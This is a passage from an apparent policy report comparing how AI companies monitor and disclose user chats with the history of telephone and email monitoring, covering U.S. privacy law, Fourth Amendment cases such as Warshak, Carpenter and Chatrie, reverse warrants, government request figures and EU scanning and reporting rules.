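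This works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a company's stolen API key, the company has a strong reason to investigate and knows better than Anthropic which activity is normal. But if the customer is the adversary, they would receive the alert and learn what triggered it. Providers therefore have to vet customers carefully before giving them this kind of control.

In sealed processing, also known as confidential computing, the model runs on hardware designed to prevent even its operator from looking inside. The hardware gives the user's device a signed proof of which software it is running. Apple has used servers built on similar principles for some of its AI features since 2024. The operator can still run misuse checks inside the sealed system, but it learns only what the approved software releases.

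Suppose that the user who planned the campaign against Takaichi had been working under each of these designs.

| Design | What OpenAI's investigators would have had |
|---|---|
| Stored chats, opened only with a reason and a log entry | The plan and the status reports, once someone had grounds to open the account |
| Zero retention, with each request checked separately | Perhaps an alert when ChatGPT refused to help, but no text |
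| Records held by the customer | The category and severity of an alert, while the user received the details |
| Sealed processing | Whatever the software was built to release, probably also a category |

In the last three cases, OpenAI could have closed the account, but it would not have had the hashtag, the dissidents' names or the two documents it compared. Nobody could have programmed a classifier in advance to release an obscure Japanese phrase that turned out to matter. Investigators also couldn't have gone back to the text with a new question after finding something on X.

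So far these designs have probably led to little loss of intelligence, because they are mostly for vetted businesses, while many of the published cases involve ordinary ChatGPT and Claude accounts. Extending them to everyone would end most of the intelligence work that companies have published. For consumer chats, a provider could instead encrypt stored conversations and require two people to approve reading an account's conversations, based on a classifier's flag or a credible tip. Investigators could still have pursued the Takaichi case, and Anthropic could still have followed up the tip about the radio station in Bangui, but they could no longer browse accounts on a hunch. Users would still have to trust the company to follow its own rules, and a court could still order it to open the files.

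## How telephone and email companies handled the same problem

Telephone companies could listen to calls on their own lines, and email companies can open the mailboxes they store. Both have used that power against fraud and other crime, and courts and legislatures have spent about sixty years deciding how much of this monitoring to allow.

### Listening for stolen calls

In the 1960s, American telephone networks controlled long-distance calls with audible tones. A tone of 2,600 cycles per second marked a line as not in use. People built "blue boxes" that imitated the tones. A caller would dial a toll-free number, play the 2,600-cycle tone down the line and then call another number, while the billing equipment recorded only the toll-free call.

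AT&T, which ran most of the country's network, responded in 1964 with a secret programme called Project Greenstar. Its equipment sampled long-distance calls in several cities and recorded those with suspicious tones, and staff in New York listened to the tapes. According to Phil Lapsley's history of telephone hacking, *Exploding the Phone* (2013), AT&T monitored about 33 million calls and recorded at least 1.5 million of them before it stopped in 1970. Many of the recorded callers had probably done nothing wrong, since faults and noise can also produce odd tones. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* revealed the programme to the public in 1975.

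While Greenstar was still secret, courts first ruled on how far a telephone company could listen to calls to protect itself. These cases concerned recordings of individual suspects. In *Alvin Bubis v. United States of America* (1967), the recordings had led to a conviction for sending betting information across state lines. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a company may monitor a line to catch fraud, but it reversed the conviction because this company had continued monitoring after it had "ample evidence" of the illegal use.

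The company in the Fifth Circuit's *Kenneth Herbert Hanna and Nathan Modell v. United States of America* (1968) was more restrained. Its recorder cut off automatically 35 to 45 seconds after the tone. The company needed some sound to show that the call had gone through and that a blue box had produced the tone, since a high-pitched scream could come close to it. It told the FBI about the recordings and gave them to a grand jury under subpoena. The Fifth Circuit ultimately held that nobody had obtained the information unlawfully. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, over a dissent, in *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969). The two appeals courts read the law somewhat differently, but they were also judging different conduct by the companies.

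Meanwhile, Congress had learned how much telephone companies listened to calls for other reasons. Time reported Senator Edward Long's statement that AT&T had monitored 36 million calls in 1965 and that even the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had only just learned of it. Long's subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned telephone executives in 1966. Two years later, Congress passed a wiretap law with an exception for providers, which is still in the U.S. Code (2023). A provider's staff may intercept, disclose or use a communication as a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property". However, companies that carry voice calls for the public may monitor at random only to check the equipment or the quality of service. AT&T kept Greenstar running for almost two years after the law passed.

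The ban on random monitoring doesn't apply to email or internet traffic. A slide in USENIX's *System Operator Privileges* therefore tells system administrators that telephone companies face tighter limits than internet providers, and that a provider may log every keystroke of a suspected intruder.

Some telephone companies caught fraud without recording speech. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony about the Central Telephone Company in Las Vegas, which gave the FBI about 32 telephone numbers between April and October 1973. The company started with printouts of calls to toll-free numbers. A 20-minute call to an airline's information desk looked odd, so the company connected the caller's line to a device that printed signals on paper tape. FBI agents then checked who lived at the address and got a search warrant, and the company told them when someone was using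 a blue box. Some searches found no device. Five cases led to indictments, and prosecutors declined seven others, including one against a man whose wife used his home-made box to call her mother once a week.

The method had a drawback, because without a recorded voice, the company's lawyer, Karl Berolzheimer, warned, a court might not accept that the defendant had made the call. The FBI made up for this by arriving while the box was in use, but an agent thought this would be almost impossible in a big city with tall apartment buildings. AT&T compromised, and by 1978 it was taping only a small part of a call once it was sure of fraud, according to the newspaper article *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*.

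Anthropic reviews accounts in a similar order, with software first and people last. But an AI company can't copy the telephone companies' method entirely. Toll fraud left traces in tones and bills, while an account used for a romance scam may look like any other busy account until a person or software examines the messages.

The Bubis ruling is harder to apply. Under the court's reasoning, a provider should probably stop reading once it has enough evidence to close an account. But the telephone company was protecting its own revenue, and a few recorded calls were enough for that. An AI company trying to find a scammer's victims may have a good reason to keep reading after it has proved the fraud. It should at least have to state that reason, because "we might learn more" would have justified everything the telephone company did to Bubis.

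### Wiretaps built into the network

As telephone networks became digital, the FBI feared losing the ability to carry out court-approved wiretaps. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required carriers to design their networks so that they could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended this requirement to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* notes that CALEA also widened the provider exception to cover electronic communications more fully.

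Police kept their access, but the systems that provided it also became valuable to spies. In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have reached the systems used for wiretaps. The FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed the following month that hackers linked to China had copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The hackers had also stolen call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine affected American carriers.

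The public statements about the breach don't establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, though critics of CALEA often cite it as proof that wiretap access is a back door for hackers. Carriers would have had call records to steal even without those systems. But a list of people under surveillance is unusually valuable to a foreign intelligence service, which can check it for the names of its own agents.

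CALEA covers telecommunications carriers, so it doesn't require AI companies to build anything similar, but they have built some of it for their own purposes. An intruder who reached a threat intelligence team's case files could learn which hacking groups the company had noticed, which traces had revealed them, and which of their accounts it hadn't yet connected to them. The intruder might also get the stolen data that those groups had uploaded.

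A telephone company normally keeps a record of a call but not the conversation, whereas an AI company may have years of stored chats. A break-in at an AI company could therefore do much more harm. AI companies have good reason to keep case files apart from their ordinary systems and to test whether an employee with a stolen password could search everyone's chats.

### Two searches of email

In 2012, Microsoft learned that someone had leaked unreleased Windows software to a blogger in France. The blogger used Hotmail, Microsoft's own email service. With approval from the company's lawyers, investigators opened the blogger's mailbox and found messages from Alex Kibkalo, a Microsoft employee. The search became public when the FBI arrested Kibkalo in March 2014. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to three months in prison.

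Microsoft's terms allowed the search, and the Stored Communications Act, the American law on stored messages, probably did too, because it lets a provider access its own systems. Many customers were still angry. Microsoft first replied that it could not have asked for a court order, because courts don't issue orders for companies to search themselves. It promised that before any future search, a former federal judge would have to agree that the evidence was strong enough for a court order if one were available, and that it would publish the number of searches. About a week later, it said that if it suspected a customer of trafficking in property stolen from Microsoft, it would now refer the case to the police instead of reading the customer's private content itself.

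An AI company is in nearly the same position when it suspects a customer of harming it. When OpenAI investigates a competitor for copying its models, as it did with Moonshot, OpenAI is the victim, the investigator and the judge. Microsoft's first promise would suit such cases, since an outside reviewer could examine the grounds for suspicion before OpenAI's staff opened any of the customer's data.

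But Microsoft's final rule would work badly for fraud against strangers. Microsoft could go to the police because it had a named suspect and evidence from outside the mailbox. An AI company often has only a classifier's flag, and most flagged users may be innocent. Referring them all to the police without review would expose many more people to police scrutiny than a brief internal check would.

The Yahoo case began with a government demand. In October 2016, Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming mail for information specified by American intelligence officials. Yahoo's security team found the program that year and at first thought hackers had installed it. According to Reuters, security chief Alex Stamos resigned after learning that the chief executive had approved it. The *New York Times* then reported that Yahoo was following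 a secret court order and had adapted its existing filters for spam and child abuse images to look for a digital signature linked to a state-backed terrorist group. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems, but didn't say whether it had existed in 2015.

If the reports are right, Yahoo turned a filter that customers probably welcomed into an intelligence tool by changing what it searched for. An AI company whose classifiers are language models with written instructions could do the same even more easily, by adding a sentence about a foreign ministry, and users would notice nothing. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping a permanent record of every change to those instructions and having its security and privacy teams approve each one. Yahoo's security team apparently didn't know about the change to its filter. These measures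 can't defeat a valid secret order, but they make it harder for a few executives to comply without anyone inside the company objecting.

### Matching known images

Image matching is the most widely accepted form of scanning. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed a leading version, PhotoDNA, in 2009. The software calculates a fingerprint, or hash, from each picture and compares it with the hashes of images that specialists have already confirmed as child sexual abuse material. Unlike an ordinary file hash, this kind stays similar if somebody resizes the picture or changes it slightly. Nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash. American law requires companies to report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) if they discover it, but doesn't require them to search for it.

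A match is much more specific than a classifier's score because it identifies an image that a person has already examined. Matching also reveals almost nothing about customers whose pictures don't match. Its main weakness is that it can't find new images. The lists of known images grow only because companies first detect unknown material by other means, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety*, a page by the IWF, a British organisation that finds and removes such images and campaigns for scanning. AI-generated images make this weakness worse because each one may be new.

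AI companies can use the same method to recognise known malware or a stolen database, but it would rarely find the documents that make uploads valuable. A status report on a covert operation is usually new, and a scammer can have a model reword a letter in seconds. People also agree less about what belongs on the list. Almost everyone can agree to search for confirmed images of child abuse, but a list of forbidden political documents would be a tool of censorship.

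### When a company's search becomes the government's

In *United States v. Glanzer* (Ninth Circuit, 1975), Kenneth Glanzer, a blue-box user, argued that his telephone company's tapes violated the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches. Courts generally rejected this argument when a company had acted on its own, because the amendment applies to the government.

Under the private search rule, if a company searches on its own initiative and gives the police what it finds, the police can use it as evidence and look again at what the company has already examined. They generally need a warrant to go further. If the government asked for or encouraged the search, the company may have acted as its agent. If it did, the search must meet the same standard as a police search. To decide, courts consider how involved the government was and whether the company had its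 own reasons to look.

Two appeals courts applied the rule to image matching. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had stopped an email because one of its four attached pictures matched a known image. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government body, or at least the government's agent. AOL had checked only one picture, so NCMEC carried out a new search without a warrant when it opened the rest. Ackerman still lost, because the courts found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

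In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software found that all four pictures attached to an email matched images someone at the company had previously viewed and classified. No Google employee had looked at the emailed copies, and a police officer opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the officer had learned more from seeing the pictures than Google had learned from the matches, and overturned the conviction. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had allowed police to open matched files in similar cases, so whether police need a warrant depends partly on where the case is heard.

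Under these rulings, an AI company's log of which files its investigators opened becomes evidence. Suppose an investigator opens three of a suspect's ten files and sends all ten to the FBI. Under the reasoning in Wilson, agents could read those three without a warrant but not the other seven. The outcome is less clear if a language model had summarised all ten. A summary gives the police far more information than a hash match does, but it doesn't mean that a person has read the files. The safest course is to record which files people have opened and which only software has processed, and to tell the police which are which.

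The company should also record who suggested each search. If the FBI sends a warning about a hacking group to several AI companies, and one of them checks its own service because it wants to remove the hackers, that company has a good case that the search was private. If an agent calls to ask for a particular customer's chats about a particular crime, the company should ask for a legal order. The Las Vegas telephone company came close to searching on the government's behalf, because it usually put its device on a suspect's line at about the time the FBI brought a subpoena, and it told agents when to enter the home.

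These rules matter less for many of the operations that AI companies report publicly. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States, and a Russian propagandist in Russia is unlikely to face an American court. The rules matter most for American suspects, including innocent ones, whom a classifier may flag just as easily.

### The European rule on scanning messages

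By contrast, European Union law starts by protecting the confidentiality of electronic communications, and since December 2020 that protection has covered webmail and messaging apps. The change created legal uncertainty for companies that had been voluntarily scanning for child sexual abuse. Reports from accounts in the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. This figure measures detection, not abuse, but it suggests that detection can depend heavily on whether companies feel legally safe.

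A temporary EU rule in 2021 let email and messaging companies resume scanning for child sexual abuse material. In March 2026, the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. The rule lapsed on 3 April, but Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning.

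In July, Parliament accepted a new temporary rule after excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The rule took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028. In *The Chat Control 1.0 saga*, the privacy group EDRi welcomed the protection for encryption but objected that the rule still allows mass surveillance.

Negotiations over a permanent law continue. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that at least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, only of specific users, and only with advance approval. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that negotiators were still divided on important points on 2 December and that the next round was due on 8 December.

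The temporary rule covers services that carry messages between people, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary chatbot conversations. AI companies still have to follow the GDPR, which is more general. The table compares the conditions in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) with what AI companies do with consumer chats.

| | European rule for messages | Consumer chats with AI |
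|---|---|---|
| What a company may search for | Child sexual abuse only | Any violation of the company's usage rules |
| How software may scan text | It may detect suspicious patterns but not work out what the message says | Anthropic's classifiers are language models that interpret the text |
| Longest storage of suspicious content | 12 months | Usually up to 2 years for Claude; no fixed limit for ChatGPT in Europe after a ban |
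| Error rates | Companies must report them every year | Companies rarely publish them |

The first two conditions would make most threat intelligence impossible. OpenAI could not have compared the plan against Takaichi with the later status report without interpreting their contents. The other two would do much less damage. A provider could publish its error rates without revealing how its classifiers work, and a 12-month limit with exceptions for open cases would protect many wrongly flagged users.

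The European rule also requires a person to confirm a suspected new image or attempt at grooming before the company reports it. This protects users from false reports to the police, but it means a stranger reads some innocent people's messages. AI companies face the same trade-off whenever they add human review to make their decisions more accurate.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A telephone company carries conversations between other people, whereas a ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI's own system, which has to process the words to answer them. This difference matters legally. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* explains that American federal law generally allows interception if one party has agreed to it beforehand, and a company that receives a message is arguably a party itself. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent for certain conversations,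 but it's hard to identify an eavesdropper in a direct chat between a user and a provider.

However, the need to process a message doesn't by itself justify having staff read it. Telephone equipment also had to process sound, and email software has to process text to filter spam or search a mailbox. An AI company is more like a translation agency than a telephone or email company. A translator has to read a customer's letter, and a customer who hands over a plan for a fraud has little reason to complain if the translator notices. The customer would have more reason to complain if the agency kept every letter for years, or let its managers look through them for anything interesting. Similarly, being a party to the exchange gives an AI company a good reason to notice misuse, but a much weaker reason to store and study messages without limit.

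In another respect, an AI company has a stronger reason to act than a telephone company did, because its product can help produce the fraudster's messages. ChatGPT, for example, translated messages for the "Date Bait" scammers. An AI company can also refuse a single request without closing the account or showing the conversation to anyone, which a carrier could hardly do during a telephone call. Refusal is often the less intrusive choice, though it won't help a victim who has already sent money.

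The comparison with carriers is much closer when the model handles messages from people other than the user. An AI agent that sorts a user's inbox sends the provider emails from friends, doctors and colleagues, none of whom chose to write to an AI company. The victims who answered the automated part of "Date Bait" probably didn't know that their words were going to OpenAI either. For these messages, the limits that courts and legislatures placed on carriers are a sensible minimum.

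## When a company may or must give conversations to a government

An investigator who finds a serious plan in a user's chats may want to report it to the police, or the police may ask for the chats first. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs both situations for American telephone and email companies. It limits what they may hand over voluntarily and sets out what the government needs before it can compel them. The Act probably covers companies like OpenAI and Anthropic too, but no court has settled the question.

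### How the Stored Communications Act works

The Act applies to two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive messages, while a remote computing service offers storage or processing to the public over a network. According to Lawfare, the distinction probably made more sense in 1986. A modern email company usually counts as both.

Under the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, a company that offers either service to the public may not knowingly disclose the content of its customers' communications to anyone. The ban on disclosing account data applies only to disclosures to governments. A company may therefore give another company a scammer's email address, but not the scammer's messages.

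The exceptions to the ban permit disclosure but don't require it. One exception is consent, which either the sender or the intended recipient of a message can give. An AI company might argue that its users consented when they accepted a privacy policy that mentions disclosure to governments. That argument would be risky, because the ban would have little effect if such a general statement counted as consent.

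A provider may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. OpenAI could probably rely on this exception if someone were copying its models or using a stolen API key. It fits "Date Bait" badly, since the scammers were defrauding men in Indonesia, not OpenAI.

In an emergency, a provider may give content to a government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that disclosure can't wait. It may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency. Most fraud and propaganda would not qualify. The Act defines a governmental entity as an American authority, so the exception doesn't clearly allow a company to send content directly to foreign police.

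Another exception covers content that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. Threat intelligence teams can rarely use this exception, because they examine accounts deliberately.

If no exception applies, or the company declines to use one, the government needs a legal order. The table follows the text of the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*.

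| What the government wants | The least it needs under the Act |
|---|---|
| Name, address, connection times, network address, means of payment | A subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval |
| Other account records | A court order based on "specific and articulable facts" |
| Content in electronic storage for 180 days or less | A warrant |
| Older content, or content held by a remote computing service | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer |

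To get a court order, the government must show reasonable grounds to believe the data is relevant and material to a criminal investigation. A warrant is harder to get because a judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what the police may search for.

The 180-day line dates from a time when people downloaded their email and anything left on a server for months looked abandoned. Under this rule, a flagged chat that Anthropic keeps for two years would lack the Act's strictest protection for about three quarters of that time. McCutcheon (2024) argues that the rule is impractical at best and unconstitutional at worst. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose replacing it with a single warrant requirement for all content. Congress has not done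 so, but under the government request policy that OpenAI (2026) put into effect in January, its American company already discloses content to American police only with a warrant or equivalent, except in emergencies.

The government can also tell a provider to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it seeks an order. It doesn't need a judge's approval for this. OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, so without a preservation request, the chat may be gone before the government gets a warrant.

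### Whether a chatbot company falls under the Act

In a guest lecture at Harvard Law School on 31 March 2026, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argued that it does. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* starts from ordinary websites. When somebody visits one, a browser and a computer exchange information, with no person at the other end. Courts have treated such exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years. They have also treated search queries and text typed into forms as content. A prompt looks much the same, and the model's answer conveys the substance of the exchange just as the prompt does. Pfefferkorn concludes that AI companies provide at least one of the two kinds of service, and possibly both.

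She draws on Pell and Salgado, who argue from the Act's legislative history that a prompt can be content even if nobody else receives it. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* names OpenAI alongside Google and Verizon as a provider covered by the wider 1986 statute.

The government has acted as though it agrees. In September 2025, a federal agent investigating child exploitation obtained a warrant for data about a ChatGPT user, and his affidavit cited the Act's provisions for both kinds of service. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the Act applies, but admits that the agent may simply have reused a template written for email. The affidavit is also weak evidence because a warrant is the strongest order available, so the agent lost nothing by citing the Act. The government's view would be clearer if it had asked for chats with only a subpoena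 and had to defend that in court.

The contrary argument is that an AI company is arguably a party to the chat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, the Act doesn't apply when the government seeks records from a party to the communication. A friend who receives an email may show it to the police, and OpenAI could claim the same right. The website cases establish that a prompt is a communication, but they don't fully answer this argument, because if the company is the prompt's intended recipient, it might also be able to give the consent that lifts the ban on disclosure.

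Pfefferkorn's side can reply that users are processing their own text with a tool, much as they would with an online word processor, rather than writing to the company's staff. That makes the company look like a remote computing service, but the Act protects content on such a service only if the provider holds it solely to provide storage or processing and isn't authorised to access it to provide other services. A company that trains future models on its users' chats may fail that test. Monitoring for misuse is easier to defend as part of running the service. By this reasoning, a business whose contract forbids training has a stronger claim to the Act's protection than a consumer who left the training setting on.

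The meaning of "electronic storage" is also disputed. The Act defines it as temporary storage on the way to delivery, or storage for backup, and some courts have held that messages a user has already opened don't qualify. A saved chat history is almost entirely text the user has already seen.

Lawyers on a 2026 conference panel weighed these arguments and thought the Act likely covered many chatbots, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. They acknowledged that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. Pfefferkorn's reading seems better, since Congress wanted to protect private material that people leave with computer companies, but the argument about the recipient is serious enough that a company shouldn't treat the matter as settled.

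*The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how the same two definitions also shape other laws, including Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The government has used Section 702 to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. An AI company that calls itself a communication service to protect users from local police may therefore make it easier for intelligence agencies to demand the chats of users abroad.

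If the Act doesn't apply, neither its ban nor its exceptions apply. A company could then voluntarily give chats to the police, limited only by its own promises and other privacy laws. The police could also try to get chats with a subpoena, so company policies, which differ, would matter a great deal. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, asks for "appropriate legal process", which according to Pfefferkorn may be a subpoena, a court order or a warrant. Companies would also lose the Act's protection from lawsuits when they obey a valid order. For users in the United States, the main remaining protection would be the Fourth Amendment.

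### From bank records to phone locations

For decades, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect information people had voluntarily given to a company. Under this third-party doctrine, the police didn't need a warrant to get a customer's bank records (1976) or the phone numbers they dialled (1979). If courts applied the doctrine strictly, the Fourth Amendment wouldn't protect any prompt sent to an AI provider.

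The Sixth Circuit refused to apply the third-party doctrine to email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Federal agents had obtained about 27,000 emails without a warrant from the internet provider of Steven Warshak, who ran a company selling herbal supplements. The court compared email to letters and telephone calls, which stay private even though a postal worker could open a letter and an operator could listen to a call. It held that the agents had needed a warrant, and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed them to obtain the emails without one. Prosecutors could still use the emails because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith.

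Warshak binds courts in only four states, but large technology companies now routinely demand a warrant for content nationwide. The court also said that customers might lose their expectation of privacy if a provider stated that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their email. That is awkward for AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which tell users that they monitor for misuse.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine. The police had obtained records of which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search, because they revealed far more than bank records and the suspect hadn't shared them in any ordinary sense. Nobody can use a mobile phone without creating them. The Court called its decision narrow.

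The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6-3 on 29 June 2026. After a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its users' location records for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google first supplied data without names, the police narrowed the list, and Google then identified three people, including Okello Chatrie, who became the defendant.

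The government argued that two hours of location data revealed little and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. The Court rejected both arguments because the Fourth Amendment applies however little a search reveals, and because almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that users reasonably regard Location History as their own, as they do emails, documents and photographs stored on Google's servers. The Court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid, and it left room for searches without a warrant in emergencies.

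### What Chatrie leaves open for prompts

The decision concerns location records, so it doesn't directly protect chats. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal ruling on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. But Kagan's reasoning fits chats well. A person's chats are at least as revealing as their movements, and a document doesn't obviously become less private because its owner asked a model to edit it. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that stored material is more likely to be protected the more users treat it as their own. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the majority's approach could extend to search histories and Amazon purchases.

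The government can still argue that a phone reports its location in the background, whereas a user deliberately types and sends a prompt. The passage about monitoring in Warshak could also become important. The panellists in the Perkins Coie summary thought that someone who used several AI agents or outside plug-ins might have a weaker claim because many firms could see the data.

Courts will probably require a warrant for ordinary consumer chats. Companies should already insist on one, even if this sometimes delays the police unnecessarily, because they can't take chats back after wrongly handing them over in response to a subpoena.

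The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreign adversaries, so they may gain more from the Act than from Chatrie. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that the Act protects a foreign citizen's email stored in the United States. If the Act covers AI companies, American police could need an order to get the chats of a scam worker in Cambodia.

Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that one defendant's chats with Claude did not have the privilege that protects conversations with a lawyer. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home under a warrant; Anthropic did not supply them.

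Judge Jed Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it, though the judge said the answer might have been different if they had. He also found that the chats weren't confidential, because Anthropic had warned users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. The documents didn't count as lawyers' preparation for a trial either, because Heppner had made them on his own.

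The third of these points is in tension with Chatrie, which the Supreme Court decided four months later. Rakoff treated acceptance of a privacy policy as a reason to expect disclosure, while Kagan gave little weight to what people agree to when they turn on an app. The two rulings can both be right, because privilege is a narrow exception that keeps relevant evidence out of court, whereas a warrant requirement only makes the police persuade a judge first. After Heppner, people under investigation should assume that prosecutors can use what they told a chatbot, if it was obtained lawfully.

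### Asking for everyone who typed a phrase

The warrant served on OpenAI in September 2025 required the company to identify a user from a prompt. Investigators knew their suspect only by an online username, but he had told an undercover agent about two of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers. Neither prompt had anything to do with the crime. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant described the user by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's answers, and it required OpenAI to supply his name, network addresses and other identifying data for April 2025.

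This was close to an ordinary warrant because the description almost certainly fitted only one person. A more common phrase would match other people too. In the hypothetical service with 100 million accounts, a question typed by one user in a million would identify 100 people. If one of them committed the crime, the police would also receive the identities of 99 who didn't.

Courts disagree about such reverse warrants. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. In a 2023 Colorado case, police had used a warrant to identify everyone who had searched Google for the address of a house before it burned down. The state's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the results because the police had acted in good faith. Chatrie left the question to the lower courts, though Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson,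 joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled the later stages of that search unreasonable. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the case may also affect warrants for search terms.

The police may ask for such a warrant, and a judge may approve it, but nobody can yet say how common a phrase can be before the warrant becomes invalid. A sensible test would be whether the police can explain why the phrase should identify very few people. The rare Japanese hashtag in the plan against Sanae Takaichi might pass if the police limited the search to the days before anyone posted it publicly, but "how to hide money from the tax office" would not.

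AI companies can also search conversations by meaning, using tools like Clio that group similar ones. A warrant for everyone who discussed hiding money, in any wording, would reach many more innocent people than one for everyone who typed an exact phrase, and the list of people would depend on how software classified their conversations.

OpenAI's policy requires a government request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, which gives the company grounds to refuse a broad search. Google's experience suggests that OpenAI should expect broad requests. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. An AI company could also store chats on users' devices, but it would lose most of its threat intelligence.

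### How often governments ask

AI companies still receive few requests, though the number sent to OpenAI is rising quickly. The table combines the latest figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page with earlier reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. It has no OpenAI figures for the first half of 2025.

| Company and period | Account data | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
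| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content, 146 of 224 requests for account data, and one of ten emergency requests. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that OpenAI doesn't hand over chats whenever an officer calls something an emergency. Anthropic provided data for both of the content requests it received and seven of the 20 other requests. As of July 2026, it had listed no newer report.

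National security demands are harder to count, because companies are allowed to publish the totals only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024.

Far more information leaves these companies without any government request. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 legally required reports on child sexual abuse material, about 870 for every content request it received. The tables don't include cases in which a company contacts the police on its own initiative, since OpenAI's emergency figures count only formal requests from law enforcement. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often either company reports a scammer or a would-be attacker, which would be the most useful number for judging their threat intelligence work. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months, so if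 it referred even a tiny share of them to the police, referrals would outnumber requests.

### Duties to report in Europe and China

American law has no general rule that a company must report a crime it discovers. In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The service must also give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers past crimes and ones that are likely to happen, but it doesn't require companies to look for them.

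A hosting service is one that stores information at a user's request. A saved chat or an uploaded file seems to fit, but it's less clear that a whole chatbot does. OpenAI's Irish company filed its *Transparency Report 2025* under the Digital Services Act, and Anthropic files reports for certain features of its Claude website, so both companies accept that the law applies to part of what they offer. A cautious provider would treat a credible threat to someone in Europe as reportable without waiting for a court to settle the definition.

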